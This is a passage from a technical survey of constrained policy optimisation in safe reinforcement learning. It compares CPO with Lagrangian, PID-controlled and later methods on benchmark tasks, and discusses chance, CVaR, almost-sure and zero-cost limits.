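Achiam and colleagues justify the recovery direction as the limit of the ordinary update direction. As the excess in the example approaches 0.2, the feasible part of the circle shrinks to the point $(-0.2, 0)$, which is the recovery step. With an excess of 0.3, the recovery step leaves the policy 0.1 over the limit, and if the gradients are unchanged, the next ordinary update removes the remaining excess.

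The published pseudocode follows this step with a line search that enforces the limits of the original problem. As written, that search would reject the recovery step at every length in this example, because even the full step leaves the cost over the limit. When a policy is over its limit, OmniSafe requires only that the step does not raise the surrogate cost or leave the trust region.

Researchers disagree about how well this works. *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* describes recovery as easy because the trust region keeps each update small. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* argues that recovery can be slow to reach a feasible policy. The method it proposes instead takes a reward step first, then moves to the nearest point that meets the limit. In the example with an excess of 0.3, this gives $(-0.3, 0.16)$, which should, by the estimates, reach the limit in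 one update. However, the step is 1.7 times the radius of the trust region, and the estimates are less reliable at that distance.

*Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) keeps the reward gradient in the recovery step so that the policy loses less return while reducing cost. It gives this step only for a single constraint, as do Achiam and colleagues. With several constraints, the direction that reduces one cost fastest may increase another, so a recovery rule must specify which violation to reduce first.

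*Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization* (Sikchi, Zhou and Held, 2021), co-written by one of CPO's designers, Held, makes a more serious criticism. It found that CPO relied mostly on its recovery rule to stay near the limit, and much less on the constrained step that is supposed to prevent violations. If so, much of CPO's apparent safety in the paper's tests came from correcting violations after they happened. The paper reports that this led to many violations during training.

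### Cost shaping

CPO can also aim for a lower cost than the limit requires. Achiam and colleagues replace the cost with an upper bound:

$$C^+(s,a,s')=C(s,a,s')+\Delta(s,a,s'),\qquad \Delta\ge0$$

A policy that keeps the return of $C^+$ within $d$ also keeps the return of $C$ within $d$. In the experiments in "Constrained Policy Optimization", $\Delta$ is the predicted probability that the robot will enter an unsafe state within the next few steps. A small neural network makes this prediction, and the algorithm retrains it at every iteration on new data.

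The extra term provides a safety margin and makes the cost easier to learn from. An ordinary cost of 0 or 1 gives no signal until the robot crosses the boundary of the unsafe area. The predicted probability rises as the robot approaches, so the robot can learn to turn away earlier. In principle, a designer could also get a margin by lowering $d$, but this would not provide an earlier signal.

The size of the margin depends on the predictor, so the designer cannot set it directly. A predictor that underestimates the risk gives a smaller margin than intended. In the Ant-Circle task, an average predicted risk of 5.4% per step uses up the whole limit of 10 even if the robot never enters the unsafe area. In Ant-Gather, where the limit is 0.2, an average of 0.11% would do the same. This may be why Achiam and colleagues multiplied the term by 0.01 in that task but left it at full strength elsewhere.

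### The 2017 experiments

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on two tasks, Circle and Gather. Circle is the running task described earlier for the ant. In Gather, the robot earns 10 points for each green apple and incurs a cost of 1 for each red bomb. They used three simulated bodies: a point mass with two action dimensions, a four-legged ant with eight, and a simple humanoid with ten. They tested the humanoid only on Circle.

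| Task | Training runs (seeds) | Steps per update | Steps per run | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Circle | 5 | 50,000 | 50–65 | 5 |
| Ant-Circle | 10 | 100,000 | 500 | 10 |
| Humanoid-Circle | 10 | 50,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Point-Gather | 5 | 50,000 | 15 | 0.1 |
| Ant-Gather | 10 | 100,000 | 500 | 0.2 |

Every policy was a neural network with two hidden layers of 64 and 32 units. TRPO, which ignores the cost, exceeded the limit in all five tasks, so the limits conflicted with the reward. CPO kept costs approximately at the limit in all five, and almost exactly at it in the two point-mass tasks.

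The learning curves are averages over seeds, so individual runs can exceed the limit even when the curve is at it. Except in Point-Gather, which did not use cost shaping, the curves show the return of $C^+$ instead of the true cost, which is lower. This is a fair test of whether CPO controls the quantity it constrains, but the curves alone don't show how much of the safety comes from the constrained update and how much from the margin that cost shaping adds.

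A separate experiment compared the ant's true cost with and without shaping in both tasks. Shaping generally kept the ant closer to its limit and almost completely made up for CPO's approximation errors. CPO was still nearly within the limit without shaping, so the constrained update and recovery were mainly responsible for limiting the cost in these two tasks.

### The primal-dual baseline

Achiam and colleagues mainly compared CPO with a primal-dual method they call primal-dual optimisation (PDO). They gave PDO the same trust region and line search as CPO, so the difference in results should come mainly from how each method sets the multiplier. PDO usually ended within the limit, but during training it often went over or stayed well under. The clearest failure was the spike in Ant-Circle after the robot learned to run.

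The learning rate helps explain this lag. Achiam and colleagues tried rates of 0.001 and 0.01 and reported results for 0.01, which performed better. At that rate, a cost return 50 over the limit raises the multiplier by only 0.5 per update. A multiplier starting near zero would need at least two such updates, or 200,000 steps, to reach 1, which was far too low a coefficient in the fixed-penalty experiment on the same task. CPO would compute a new multiplier from the first batch in which the cost return exceeded the limit.

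PDO normally started with a multiplier of 0. In the point-mass tasks, Achiam and colleagues also tried starting it at 1,000, so that the agent would be cautious at first and the multiplier could fall later. This kept costs within the limit but could substantially reduce the return. But the multiplier had almost no chance to fall. With a limit of 5 and a learning rate of 0.01, it can drop by at most 0.05 per update, even if the agent incurs no cost. Falling from 1,000 to near zero would take about 20,000 updates, or a million in Point-Gather, where the limit is 0.1. The experiment therefore shows the effect of a huge and nearly constant penalty, and gives little evidence about whether a moderately high starting value would work.

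These results support the basic argument for CPO, that a multiplier which adjusts slowly can fall behind a robot that learns quickly. They don't show that every Lagrangian method has this problem to the same degree, since the paper tested one simple update rule with two learning rates. The 2017 paper argued that a high initial multiplier is inadequate in general. In the 2021 thesis, Achiam wrote only that it may be inadequate, and that the comparison between CPO and Lagrangian methods is complicated and needs further analysis.

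### Simulated tasks with a single limit

In the experiments, CPO trained networks with thousands of parameters and kept average costs near the limit on several bodies. The chain of approximations can therefore work in practice, although the worst-case bounds do not guarantee this performance. Each task had only one constraint, so the experiments do not show how well the numerical dual works with several constraints, or what to do when they conflict.

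Simulation also makes it easy to overlook how much experience learning requires. The ant learned to run around iteration 350, after about 35 million steps. A real robot that acted ten times a second would have to run continuously for 40 days, without wearing out or needing repair, to take that many steps.

A policy can satisfy the constraint and still cause many harmful events, because each update uses a large batch of runs. In Point-Gather, a batch contains about 3,300 runs, and the limit allows an average of 0.1 bombs per run. A policy exactly at the limit therefore hits about 330 bombs before each update.

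## CPO compared with Lagrangian and later methods

CPO's designers first tested it on five tasks they chose themselves, against one simple Lagrangian method. Two years later, Ray and colleagues compared it with Lagrangian versions of two standard algorithms on Safety Gym, and the ranking reversed, with the Lagrangian methods staying close to the cost limit while CPO did not. Joshua Achiam, who had led the work on CPO, was one of the later paper's three authors, so bias against CPO is unlikely to explain the result.

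### Safety Gym

Safety Gym has 18 environments with safety costs, one for every combination of three robots, three tasks and two levels of difficulty. The robots are Point, which can only turn and move forwards or backwards; Car, which steers with two independently driven wheels; and Doggo, a four-legged machine with twelve controls. Depending on the task, the robot has to reach a series of goals, press a series of highlighted buttons or push a box to a series of places. The hazards are danger zones, fragile vases, pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins, and the harder level has many more of them. Every episode has a new random layout, so the robot can't succeed by memorising one safe route. Nine more environments leave out the hazards, so researchers can check whether an algorithm can learn the task at all.

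Ray and colleagues judge a training run by three measures: the return of the final policy, its cost, and the *cost rate*, which is the average cost per step over the whole of training. The cost rate counts every unsafe step, including those within the limit, so it reflects unsafe behaviour during training even when the final policy is safe. They concede that a run whose cost varies widely can have the same rate as a steady one. With a limit of 25 unsafe steps in an episode of 1,000, the target rate is 0.025. Point and Car trained for 10 million steps, so a run exactly on target included 250,000 unsafe steps.

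### CPO's results in 2019

The table averages results over all 18 environments, with three training runs in each. The reference point is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a simpler relative of TRPO that discourages large changes in action probabilities without computing a trust region. PPO and TRPO ignored the costs here. A violation of 1 means the final policy exceeded the limit by as much as PPO did, and 0 means it stayed within the limit.

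| Method | Final return | Final violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

CPO earned more than twice the return of either Lagrangian method but reduced PPO's excess cost by only about 40%. Ray and colleagues rank any policy over the cost limit below every policy within it, and by that rule CPO did clearly worse than both Lagrangian methods.

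The Lagrangian methods were safe with the Doggo robot mainly because it achieved almost nothing. PPO-Lagrangian had a normalised return of 0.00 and TRPO-Lagrangian 0.05. CPO reached 0.55 but exceeded the limit by slightly more than PPO did. Doggo did not learn to walk both usefully and safely with any method. TRPO-Lagrangian did much better with the Point robot, keeping 57% of PPO's return with almost no violation.

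Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's failure to its approximation errors and infer that these environments are harder than the 2017 tasks, but they did not measure the errors separately. They also left out cost shaping, which had almost fully offset such errors in the 2017 experiments. They warn that their hand-tuned settings may not show any method at its best.

Small batches may have contributed too. A batch for Point or Car contained 30 episodes. If the standard deviation of episode cost is about 25, the standard error of the batch average is about 4.6, or 18% of the limit. CPO recomputes its multiplier from each batch, so this error directly affects the next step. A Lagrangian multiplier adds up small corrections from many batches, so much of the noise cancels.

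In the 2021 thesis, Achiam wrote that Safety Gym had revealed the limits of CPO and inspired a shift to improving the Lagrangian baseline.

### Why Lagrangian training oscillates

Lagrangian training tends to oscillate around the cost limit, as earlier examples showed. The multiplier accumulates the difference between the cost and the limit, so it keeps rising until the cost falls back to the limit. Because the multiplier is then at its peak, the cost keeps falling. The multiplier shrinks while the cost is below the limit, and is at its lowest when the cost climbs back to the limit, so the cost overshoots again.

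*SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) suggests that errors in the value estimates make this worse. If the policy has spent most of its time outside the safe region, the network that predicts reward has had little training data from inside it, so its predictions there may be poor when the policy enters.

In a small model of the cycle, the cost limit is 50 and the correct multiplier is 1. Each policy update changes the cost by $10(1-\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the multiplier, so the cost rises when $\lambda$ is below 1 and falls when it is above 1. Training starts with the cost at the limit and $\lambda$ at 0, and the multiplier's learning rate is 0.01. The cost climbs to 82 by the fifth update. By the tenth it is back near the limit, but $\lambda$ is now 2, so the cost keeps falling to 18 before it rises again.

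### PID control of the multiplier

Engineers know this problem from thermostats and cruise control, and a common remedy is a proportional–integral–derivative (PID) controller. Adam Stooke, Achiam and Pieter Abbeel applied it to the multiplier in 2020. With $e_k=J_C(\pi_k)-d$ for the current excess, the rule is roughly

$$\lambda_k=\max\Big(0,\;K_P\,e_k+K_I\sum_{j\le k}e_j+K_D\max\big(0,\,J_C(\pi_k)-J_C(\pi_{k-1})\big)\Big)$$

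The middle term is the ordinary Lagrangian multiplier. The proportional term, with coefficient $K_P$, responds to the current excess over the cost limit and falls to zero when the cost returns to the limit. The derivative term, with coefficient $K_D$, responds to rising cost, even when the cost is within the limit.

Adding a proportional term with $K_P=0.05$ to the small model almost removes the oscillation:

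| Update | Cost, ordinary multiplier | Multiplier | Cost, with proportional term | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 0.00 | 50.0 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 82.0 | 1.18 | 61.5 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 48.9 | 1.99 | 53.1 | 1.09 |
| 15 | 18.0 | 0.79 | 50.5 | 1.02 |
| 20 | 52.1 | 0.02 | 50.0 | 1.00 |

The cost still overshoots at first, but its peak is about 65 instead of 82.

Achiam reports the same effect in Safety Gym, where proportional control damped the swings in cost and return on a task that required the Doggo robot to press buttons. Derivative control could prevent overshoot and slow the rise in cost before it reached the limit. Raising the ordinary learning rate instead made the multiplier swing violently and lowered the return.

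A PID controller has three coefficients to tune instead of one, and its results in later tests are mixed. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found that PID control met the limit quickly on simple tasks but over-corrected on complex ones. They think coefficients that suit a conventional machine work less well for a neural network because the network's response to the penalty keeps changing as it learns.

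### How later methods change CPO's step

Other researchers kept CPO's basic problem, which is to increase reward while staying within a cost limit and changing the policy only slightly, but solved it differently. *CSPO* compares eleven earlier methods on nine tasks from Safety Gymnasium, the 2023 successor to Safety Gym. Four are navigation tasks like those in Safety Gym. In the other five, a robot earns reward for moving forward and incurs cost for going too fast. The cost limit is 25 in every task.

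Projection-based Constrained Policy Optimization (PCPO) first takes a step to improve reward, then a separate step back to the cost limit. The second step can undo much of the first, and Sun and colleagues say the resulting policies are often too conservative to be useful. In *CSPO*'s comparison on the Ant robot, PCPO earned a reward of 1,729 and CPO earned 3,056, although their costs were almost equal.

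**First-order solutions.** First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space (FOCOPS) avoids the Fisher matrix. It starts from the best new policy that any function could represent, which has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(a|s)\;\propto\;\pi_k(a|s)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{A(s,a)-\nu A_C(s,a)}{\lambda}\Big)$$

Here $\nu$ is the multiplier on cost and $\lambda$ the multiplier on divergence, as in CPO. Suppose two actions are equally likely, $\lambda=1$, and their reward advantages minus $\nu$ times their cost advantages are +0.1 and −0.1. The new probabilities are then 55% and 45%, and ordinary gradient steps bring the neural network close to this target. Constrained Update Projection (CUP) also uses first-order steps, but it improves reward first and then projects the policy onto the constraint set. Both methods save computation by avoiding CPO's matrix calculations, which Sun and colleagues found made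 training 22–32% slower. But both learn the cost multiplier gradually, so the lag returns. FOCOPS had cost spikes above 100 in two of Sun and colleagues' tasks.

**Penalties and barriers.** Interior-point Policy Optimization (IPO) adds a multiple of $\log(d-J_C)$ to the objective. This term falls without bound as the cost approaches the limit and is undefined beyond it, so IPO needs a feasible starting policy. Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization (P3O) instead applies the sharp-cornered penalty described earlier to the excess cost, which works from any starting point. Both methods require the designer to choose a coefficient. In *CSPO*'s comparison, IPO finished over the limit on eight of the nine tasks. Sun and colleagues found the opposite problem with P3O, which earned a reward of 0.8 on a navigation task where CPO earned 20.

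**Reshaped trust regions.** C-TRPO adds a barrier term to its measure of distance between policies, so policies near the cost limit count as very far away. This shrinks the trust region on that side, leaving only policies that seem safe. But the algorithm estimates cost from samples, and the true cost can be higher than the estimate. In *CSPO*'s comparison, C-TRPO met the limit on all five speed-limit tasks but on only one of the four navigation tasks, with costs between 28 and 35 on the other three.

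### Recent results on Safety Gymnasium

The method that *CSPO* proposes, Constraint-Sensitive Policy Optimization, is a Lagrangian method with an extra penalty while the policy is over the limit. Its effective multiplier is

$$\lambda+\alpha\,\frac{\max(0,\,g)}{\|\nabla g\|^2}$$

where $g$ is the estimated excess cost and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. This resembles proportional control, with a coefficient that adapts to the problem. If a small parameter change would alter the cost greatly, the gradient is large and the correction gentle. If the cost barely responds, the correction is stronger.

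The results below are for seven of the nine tasks, after 10 million training steps with five seeds. Each entry gives the return, followed by the cost in brackets.

| Task | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,056 (19.6) | 3,134 (24.3) | 3,232 (24.5) |
| Humanoid | 6,213 (18.3) | 6,415 (25.5) | 6,497 (18.0) |
| Hopper | 1,639 (28.1) | 607 (22.6) | 1,692 (7.1) |
| PointGoal | 22.6 (26.9) | 21.8 (22.0) | 23.8 (23.7) |
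| CarGoal | 26.7 (27.4) | 27.7 (26.8) | 27.1 (24.0) |
| PointButton | 7.0 (25.0) | 9.1 (24.1) | 10.2 (24.4) |
| CarButton | 0.9 (33.3) | 0.5 (25.8) | 0.7 (23.4) |

CPO exceeded the limit on four of these tasks and PPO-Lagrangian on three, so the two are much closer than they were in 2019. CSPO met the limit on all nine tasks but did not always earn the most reward. On HalfCheetah, FOCOPS earned 2,871 within the limit, compared with 2,008 for CSPO. Some of CSPO's leads are also small. On PointGoal, its confidence interval overlaps with that of an older penalty method, which earned 23.1. CSPO used a different $\alpha$ for each of the two kinds of task, while its competitors kept the same settings throughout.

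All these runs used the OmniSafe library, whose CPO code greatly overestimates the distance to the cost boundary because of the unit mismatch described earlier. A policy under the limit would then take nearly unconstrained reward steps, and a policy over it would usually take recovery steps. Costs would hover around the limit, much as they do in the navigation rows of the table. Some of CPO's shortfall may therefore come from OmniSafe's implementation.

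Sun and colleagues combine a trust region with a penalty on cost above the limit, and split each update into three easier problems. Their method, FCPO, can start from a policy that exceeds the limit. It achieved higher reward than CPO on all eight of their tasks and met the limit on six, compared with four for CPO. On the other two, PointGoal and CarGoal, FCPO had a higher cost than CPO. The paper favours the method with the lowest cost on tasks where none meets the limit, which makes CPO the best method on PointGoal. Changing the penalty coefficient from 5 to 40 did not bring FCPO within the limit on either task, although in theory a large enough coefficient should.

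Their table is weaker evidence than it looks. It comes from one training seed per method, tested on ten random seeds. The tests also replaced each randomised policy with a deterministic version, which always takes the action the network favours. The training limit applied to the randomised policy, and the two versions can behave very differently. For example, FCPO's return on PointCircle was about 47 in training and 96 in the test. CPO's entries for CarCircle are identical to P3O's, including the standard deviations, which is probably a copying error. If so, CPO's count of four is uncertain.

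Liu and colleagues' SGPC is *off-policy*, meaning it stores old experience and learns from it repeatedly, whereas CPO discards each batch after one update. When SGPC's cost network predicts that the current action will lead to excessive cost, SGPC tries 16 or 64 small random changes to that action. It then trains the policy towards the changed action that best balances reducing the predicted excess against keeping the change small. The multiplier on this correction does not shrink when the policy becomes safe, so the correction returns at full strength if the policy becomes unsafe again.

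In their tests, CPO exceeded the limit on six of eight tasks. But they trained for only 1 million steps on four of the tasks and 3 million on the others, and they note that CPO was still improving on several. Its results for four of the five tasks that all three papers share show how much this matters:

| Task | CSPO comparison, 10 million steps | FCPO comparison, 10 million steps | SGPC comparison, 1 or 3 million steps |
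|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,056 (19.6) | 3,031 (14.3) | 2,369 (35.2) |
| Humanoid | 6,213 (18.3) | 6,388 (0.2) | 5,393 (1.7) |
| PointGoal | 22.6 (26.9) | 20.0 (26.5) | 7.1 (19.4) |
| CarGoal | 26.7 (27.4) | 22.5 (30.3) | 12.1 (29.6) |

The two longer comparisons agree fairly well despite their different test procedures. CPO meets speed limits with these two robots and exceeds the limit by about 5–20% when it has to steer around hazards.

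The short runs do show the value of reusing data. On PointGoal, an ordinary off-policy Lagrangian method reached a return of 23.5, more than three times CPO's, at a cost of 24.1 after the same 3 million steps. SGPC's best version reached a return of 25.6 at a cost of 12.6. Most of SGPC's gain in return over CPO therefore came from the off-policy training it builds on, and its own contribution was mainly to halve the cost.

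*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) departs further from CPO by dropping the limit on average cost. Its algorithm, Cone-Constrained Policy Optimization (CCPO), learns a risk score that is zero only if the policy never breaks a constraint from the current state onward. It then searches for updates that both raise reward and lower risk. If the two gradients conflict, it removes from each the part that opposes the other and combines what is left.

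In the two-parameter example from the previous section, the reward gradient is $(3,4)$. If the direction that lowers risk is $(-1,0)$, the corrected gradients are $(0,4)$ and $(-0.64,0.48)$, and CCPO moves in the direction $(-1,2)$, which raises reward and lowers risk. CPO would let the cost rise as long as it stayed within its limit.

Hao and colleagues prove that every such step improves both quantities if the gradients are exact and the step is small enough. Their analysis assumes that an action in a given state always has the same outcome. In an emergency-braking test, CCPO stayed safe from every starting state they evaluated and fell short of the optimum by 1.05% on average. It also had low violation rates on four other control problems.

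### Who runs the comparisons

Researchers tested their own methods in all four 2026 papers, and each method came out well. This need not involve dishonesty, since researchers know their own algorithm best, tune it most carefully, and choose the tasks, training budget and measures. The choice of budget alone made CPO look much worse in Liu and colleagues' tests than in the other two.

In *SafeOR-Gym*, Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues (2025) tested algorithms on nine environments they built from industrial planning problems, such as running power stations, managing stock and scheduling maintenance. They had no method of their own to promote. For the problems without random events, ordinary optimisation software can compute the best possible result, so they could measure how far each algorithm fell short of it.

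The comparison covered eight algorithms on eight main case studies, again with a cost limit of 25. TRPO-Lagrangian met the limit in five cases and CPO in four, while every other method met it in fewer. An algorithm was *Pareto-efficient* in a case if no other algorithm had both a higher reward and a lower cost. TRPO-Lagrangian was Pareto-efficient in seven cases and CPO in one. CPO was therefore fairly safe, but its reward was usually too low for its level of cost, the reverse of its behaviour in Safety Gym.

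No algorithm came close to the optimum in three of the eight cases, which involved blending materials or scheduling production. Ramanujam and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the problems include yes-or-no decisions. A tiny change in an action can start a different task or make a plan impossible, so gradients poorly predict the effect of the change. The study also used OmniSafe, so the doubt about OmniSafe's version of CPO applies here too.

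The 2019 and 2025 benchmarks are the best evidence on CPO against Lagrangian methods, because neither was meant to promote a competing method. TRPO-Lagrangian outperformed CPO in both, although they used very different tasks. The trust region itself seems to help, but recomputing the multiplier from scratch at every update, as CPO does, does not clearly help.

### Choosing a method

TRPO-Lagrangian or PPO-Lagrangian is a sensible default when training in a simulator, where temporary violations do no harm. If the cost keeps oscillating around the limit, the designer can add a proportional term and then, if necessary, a derivative term. CSPO's adaptive correction is a promising alternative, but it still needs independent testing.

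CPO is most suitable for problems with a single limit, large batches and a starting policy that is already safe. It also helps when the scale of the reward changes during training, because its step does not depend on that scale. Designers should check the units in the code and set the limit somewhat below the level they need. Cost shaping can provide a further margin.

PCPO suits cases where the starting policy is far over the constraint limit and getting back under it matters more than return. FOCOPS and CUP are better for networks so large that CPO's matrix calculations take too long. P3O is easy to add to existing PPO code, but the designer needs a rough idea of the right penalty. IPO needs a safe starting policy and some room below the limit. C-TRPO also benefits from a safe start, and is worth its extra computation when violations during training would do serious harm.

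An off-policy Lagrangian method is more practical on a physical robot, where every step takes time and causes wear, and SGPC could be added to it. CCPO suits problems where any violation is unacceptable and actions have predictable results, such as braking before an obstacle.

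## What a limit on average cost still permits

Suppose one delivery robot scrapes a wall in every episode, at a cost of 1. Another knocks someone down a staircase in 1% of episodes, at a cost of 100, and does no harm in the rest. Both have an expected cost of 1 per episode, so a limit of 1 allows both, and the optimal choice between them in the CMDP is whichever delivers more parcels. A better algorithm would not help, because the two robots are equally safe as the problem is defined.

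The designer could raise the cost of a fall to 10,000, but the limit would still allow up to one fall in 10,000 episodes, and it would treat 10,000 scrapes as equal to one fall. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, accept average limits for costs such as wear and battery use, but argue that these limits do not capture the goal when any violation would be catastrophic. Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026), in *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, object that an average spreads the danger of one moment over a whole trajectory, whereas a car has to keep its distance at every moment.

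Several stricter kinds of limit exist, and most of them can rule out the second robot:

| Limit | Robot that scrapes walls | Robot that causes falls |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at most 1 | Allowed (1) | Allowed (1) |
| Cost above 10 in at most 2% of episodes | Allowed (0%) | Allowed (1%) |
| Average cost of the worst 5% of episodes at most 10 | Allowed (1) | Not allowed (20) |
| Total cost never above 10 | Allowed | Not allowed |
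| No cost at any step | Not allowed | Not allowed |

### Chance constraints and conditional value at risk

A *chance constraint* limits how often something bad happens. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines it as a limit on the probability that the total cost exceeds a threshold. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) instead requires a robot to stay within a safe set of states for the whole episode with probability at least $1-\delta$.

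A suitable limit on average cost can guarantee that at least 99% of episodes have no unsafe step, but it is stricter than that requirement. If every unsafe step costs 1, an expected cost of at most 0.01 per episode is enough for the guarantee. But a policy that spends 100 steps in danger in 0.5% of episodes, and none in the rest, also meets the 99% requirement. The limit would rule it out because its expected cost is 0.5.

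A chance constraint does not account for the severity of a violation. With a threshold of 10, an episode with a cost of 11 counts the same as one with a cost of 1,000. Small probabilities also take many episodes to estimate. The guarantee from Mestres and colleagues bounds the violation during training by the estimator's bias plus a sampling error. At each update, their condition requires about 166,000 episodes to keep the error in the estimated probability below one percentage point with 99.9% confidence. The number of episodes required for the gradient estimate grows with the number of policy parameters. A practical version of their method does not meet all their assumptions, but policies trained with it in simulation controlled a humanoid robot and flew a small drone between waypoints without collisions.

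*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) does take severity into account. It is the average cost of the worst episodes, and for a confidence level $\alpha$ it equals

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\min_\nu\Big\{\nu+\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,C-\nu)\big]\Big\}$$

With $\alpha=0.95$, the CVaR is the average cost of the worst 5% of episodes. For the robot that causes falls in 1% of episodes, a fifth of these worst episodes cost 100 and the rest cost nothing, so the CVaR is 20. If falls happened in only 0.1% of episodes, the CVaR would be 2, and a limit of 10 would allow them. CVaR also uses data inefficiently, because the worst 5% of a 30-episode batch is only one or two episodes. Chemingui, Fan and colleagues (2026) add in *SteinGate* that every policy update changes the distribution whose tail the algorithm is trying to estimate.

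### Limits on every step

A limit can also apply to the cost at each step rather than to the average. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) mentions planetary exploration and healthcare as applications that need such a limit even during training.

A state can be within the limit even though a violation is already unavoidable, as when a fast car is a metre from a wall. The agent therefore has to stay within the *viability kernel*, the set of states from which some policy can keep it safe forever. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that learns a single value function, which caps the value of the task at the estimated safety value. Agents trained this way had almost no violations in tests, but the safety guarantee applies only once learning has converged.

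Lin and colleagues use a separate emergency controller that maximises the rate at which the system survives within its safe states. Even a high survival rate may not be enough for long tasks. If the system has a 99.9% chance of staying safe at each step, its chance of surviving 1,000 steps is only 37%.

### Limits that hold with probability one

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also describes a limit on total cost that must hold *almost surely*, meaning with probability one. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) compares this with an average limit in a small example. An agent can repeatedly take an action that earns 1 and does 1 unit of damage, or stop. If average damage must not exceed 5, the best stationary policy continues with probability 5/6 each time. Its damage exceeds 5 in a third of episodes and 20 in about 2%. Under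 the almost-sure limit, the agent takes the action five times and then stops, which gives the same expected return of 5.

The second policy needs to know how much damage it has already done. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, supply this by adding the remaining safety budget $z$ to the state. It starts at the limit $d$, and after a step with cost $l_t$ it becomes

$$z_{t+1}=\frac{z_t-l_t}{\gamma}$$

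Dividing by the discount factor accounts for the lower weight of later costs. If $z$ falls below zero, the agent incurs an infinite penalty. The result is an ordinary MDP, so Bellman's principle applies again and any standard algorithm will run on it. One policy can also learn to handle many budgets.

In practice, the penalty has to be finite, which brings back the trade-off of fixed penalties. If a shortcut earns 1 extra unit of reward and exceeds the budget once in 1,000 runs, a total penalty below 1,000 will not deter the agent. It may also be impossible to stay within the budget with probability one. If the floor is sometimes wet and a slide can always end in a collision, staying parked may be the only policy without risk.

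Exact solutions are harder to compute too. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies limits on accumulated cost that must hold at every moment, and proves that the problem is NP-complete even with one state and two actions. The knapsack problem, choosing the most valuable items that fit within a weight limit, is a special case. Near-optimal solutions are easier to compute. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) gives an efficient approximation algorithm for both almost-sure and anytime limits. But with two or more anytime limits, even finding a feasible policy is NP-hard. Under anytime limits, some deterministic policy is always at least as good as any randomised one.

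### Runs of consecutive costly steps

Total cost also doesn't show how costs are spread over time. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) proposed a measure called *expected maximum consecutive cost steps* (EMCC). EMCC is the longest unbroken run of costly steps in each batch of experience, as a fraction of the episode, averaged over batches. The paper reports this average for the worst 10% of batches in each third of training.

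The experiments compared five algorithms, with three seeds each, on three Safety Gymnasium tasks and on Circle2D, a new task in which an agent approaches the centre of a forbidden circle. Circle2D episodes last 50 steps and the cost limit is 5. On the hardest level, CPO had the same cost rate over training, 0.11, as WCSAC, an off-policy method that limits CVaR. In the last third of training, however, CPO's EMCC was 0.20 and WCSAC's was 0.50, which correspond to runs of about 10 and 25 costly steps. This comparison favoured WCSAC, because CPO's batches contained ten episodes to WCSAC's one and so had more chances to include a long run.

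The final policies ranked the other way on average cost, with 8.28 for CPO and 0.01 for WCSAC. TRPO-Lagrangian had the lowest EMCC, 0.19, because it had converged on a short route straight through the forbidden area, at a cost of 9 per episode. EMCC is therefore useful only alongside total cost. It also measures duration, not severity, so a fatal collision that lasts one step barely raises it.

### Setting the limit to zero

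If no violation is acceptable, the designer could set the average limit to zero. Costs are never negative, so an average of zero means that violations have probability zero. Wagner and colleagues tested ten existing methods this way on seven Safety Gymnasium tasks, using the hardest version of the navigation tasks. Each run lasted 20 million steps, with five seeds per method. The table gives the share of episodes with no violation and, in brackets, the *safe reward*, which counts the return of any episode with a violation as zero. SB-TRPO is their own method.

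| Task | CPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | SB-TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 86% (−1.3) | 79% (0.09) | 68% (1.6) |
| CarGoal | 82% (−0.73) | 75% (0.23) | 66% (1.4) |
| PointPush | 77% (−1.2) | 78% (−0.49) | 79% (0.33) |
| CarPush | 93% (−1.3) | 89% (−0.19) | 71% (0.38) |
| CarCircle | 99% (0.96) | 81% (11) | 99% (7.5) |
| Hopper | 100% (880) | 60% (72) | 100% (860) |
| Swimmer | 99% (−3.8) | 33% (1.3) | 98% (48) |

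CPO was often the safest of the three but earned a negative reward on five tasks. With a limit of zero, some small cost nearly always remains, so CPO spends much of its time on recovery steps that ignore reward. Wagner and colleagues illustrate the harm with a small example, which can be adapted to the delivery robot. Suppose the robot sometimes drives too fast in the lobby. It could learn to drive slowly there, but recovery steps also make it less likely to enter the lobby at all, and no later step reverses this. With Lagrangian methods, the multiplier can only rise, because cost can't fall below the limit of zero.

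SB-TRPO requires each update to achieve only a fraction of the largest available cost reduction, 75% in these tests, which leaves room to improve reward. This produced useful behaviour on every task, but about a third of episodes on the two Goal tasks still contained a violation. None of the eleven methods kept more than 93% of episodes free of violations on the Goal and Push tasks.

Wagner and colleagues also raised the limit to 15 for some methods. CPO's share of violation-free episodes on Swimmer then fell from 99% to 0.1%, so nearly every episode had a violation, much like the robot that scrapes a wall every time. They conclude that a looser limit adds little reward on the easier tasks, but CPO's safe reward on CarCircle rose from 0.96 to 8.3.

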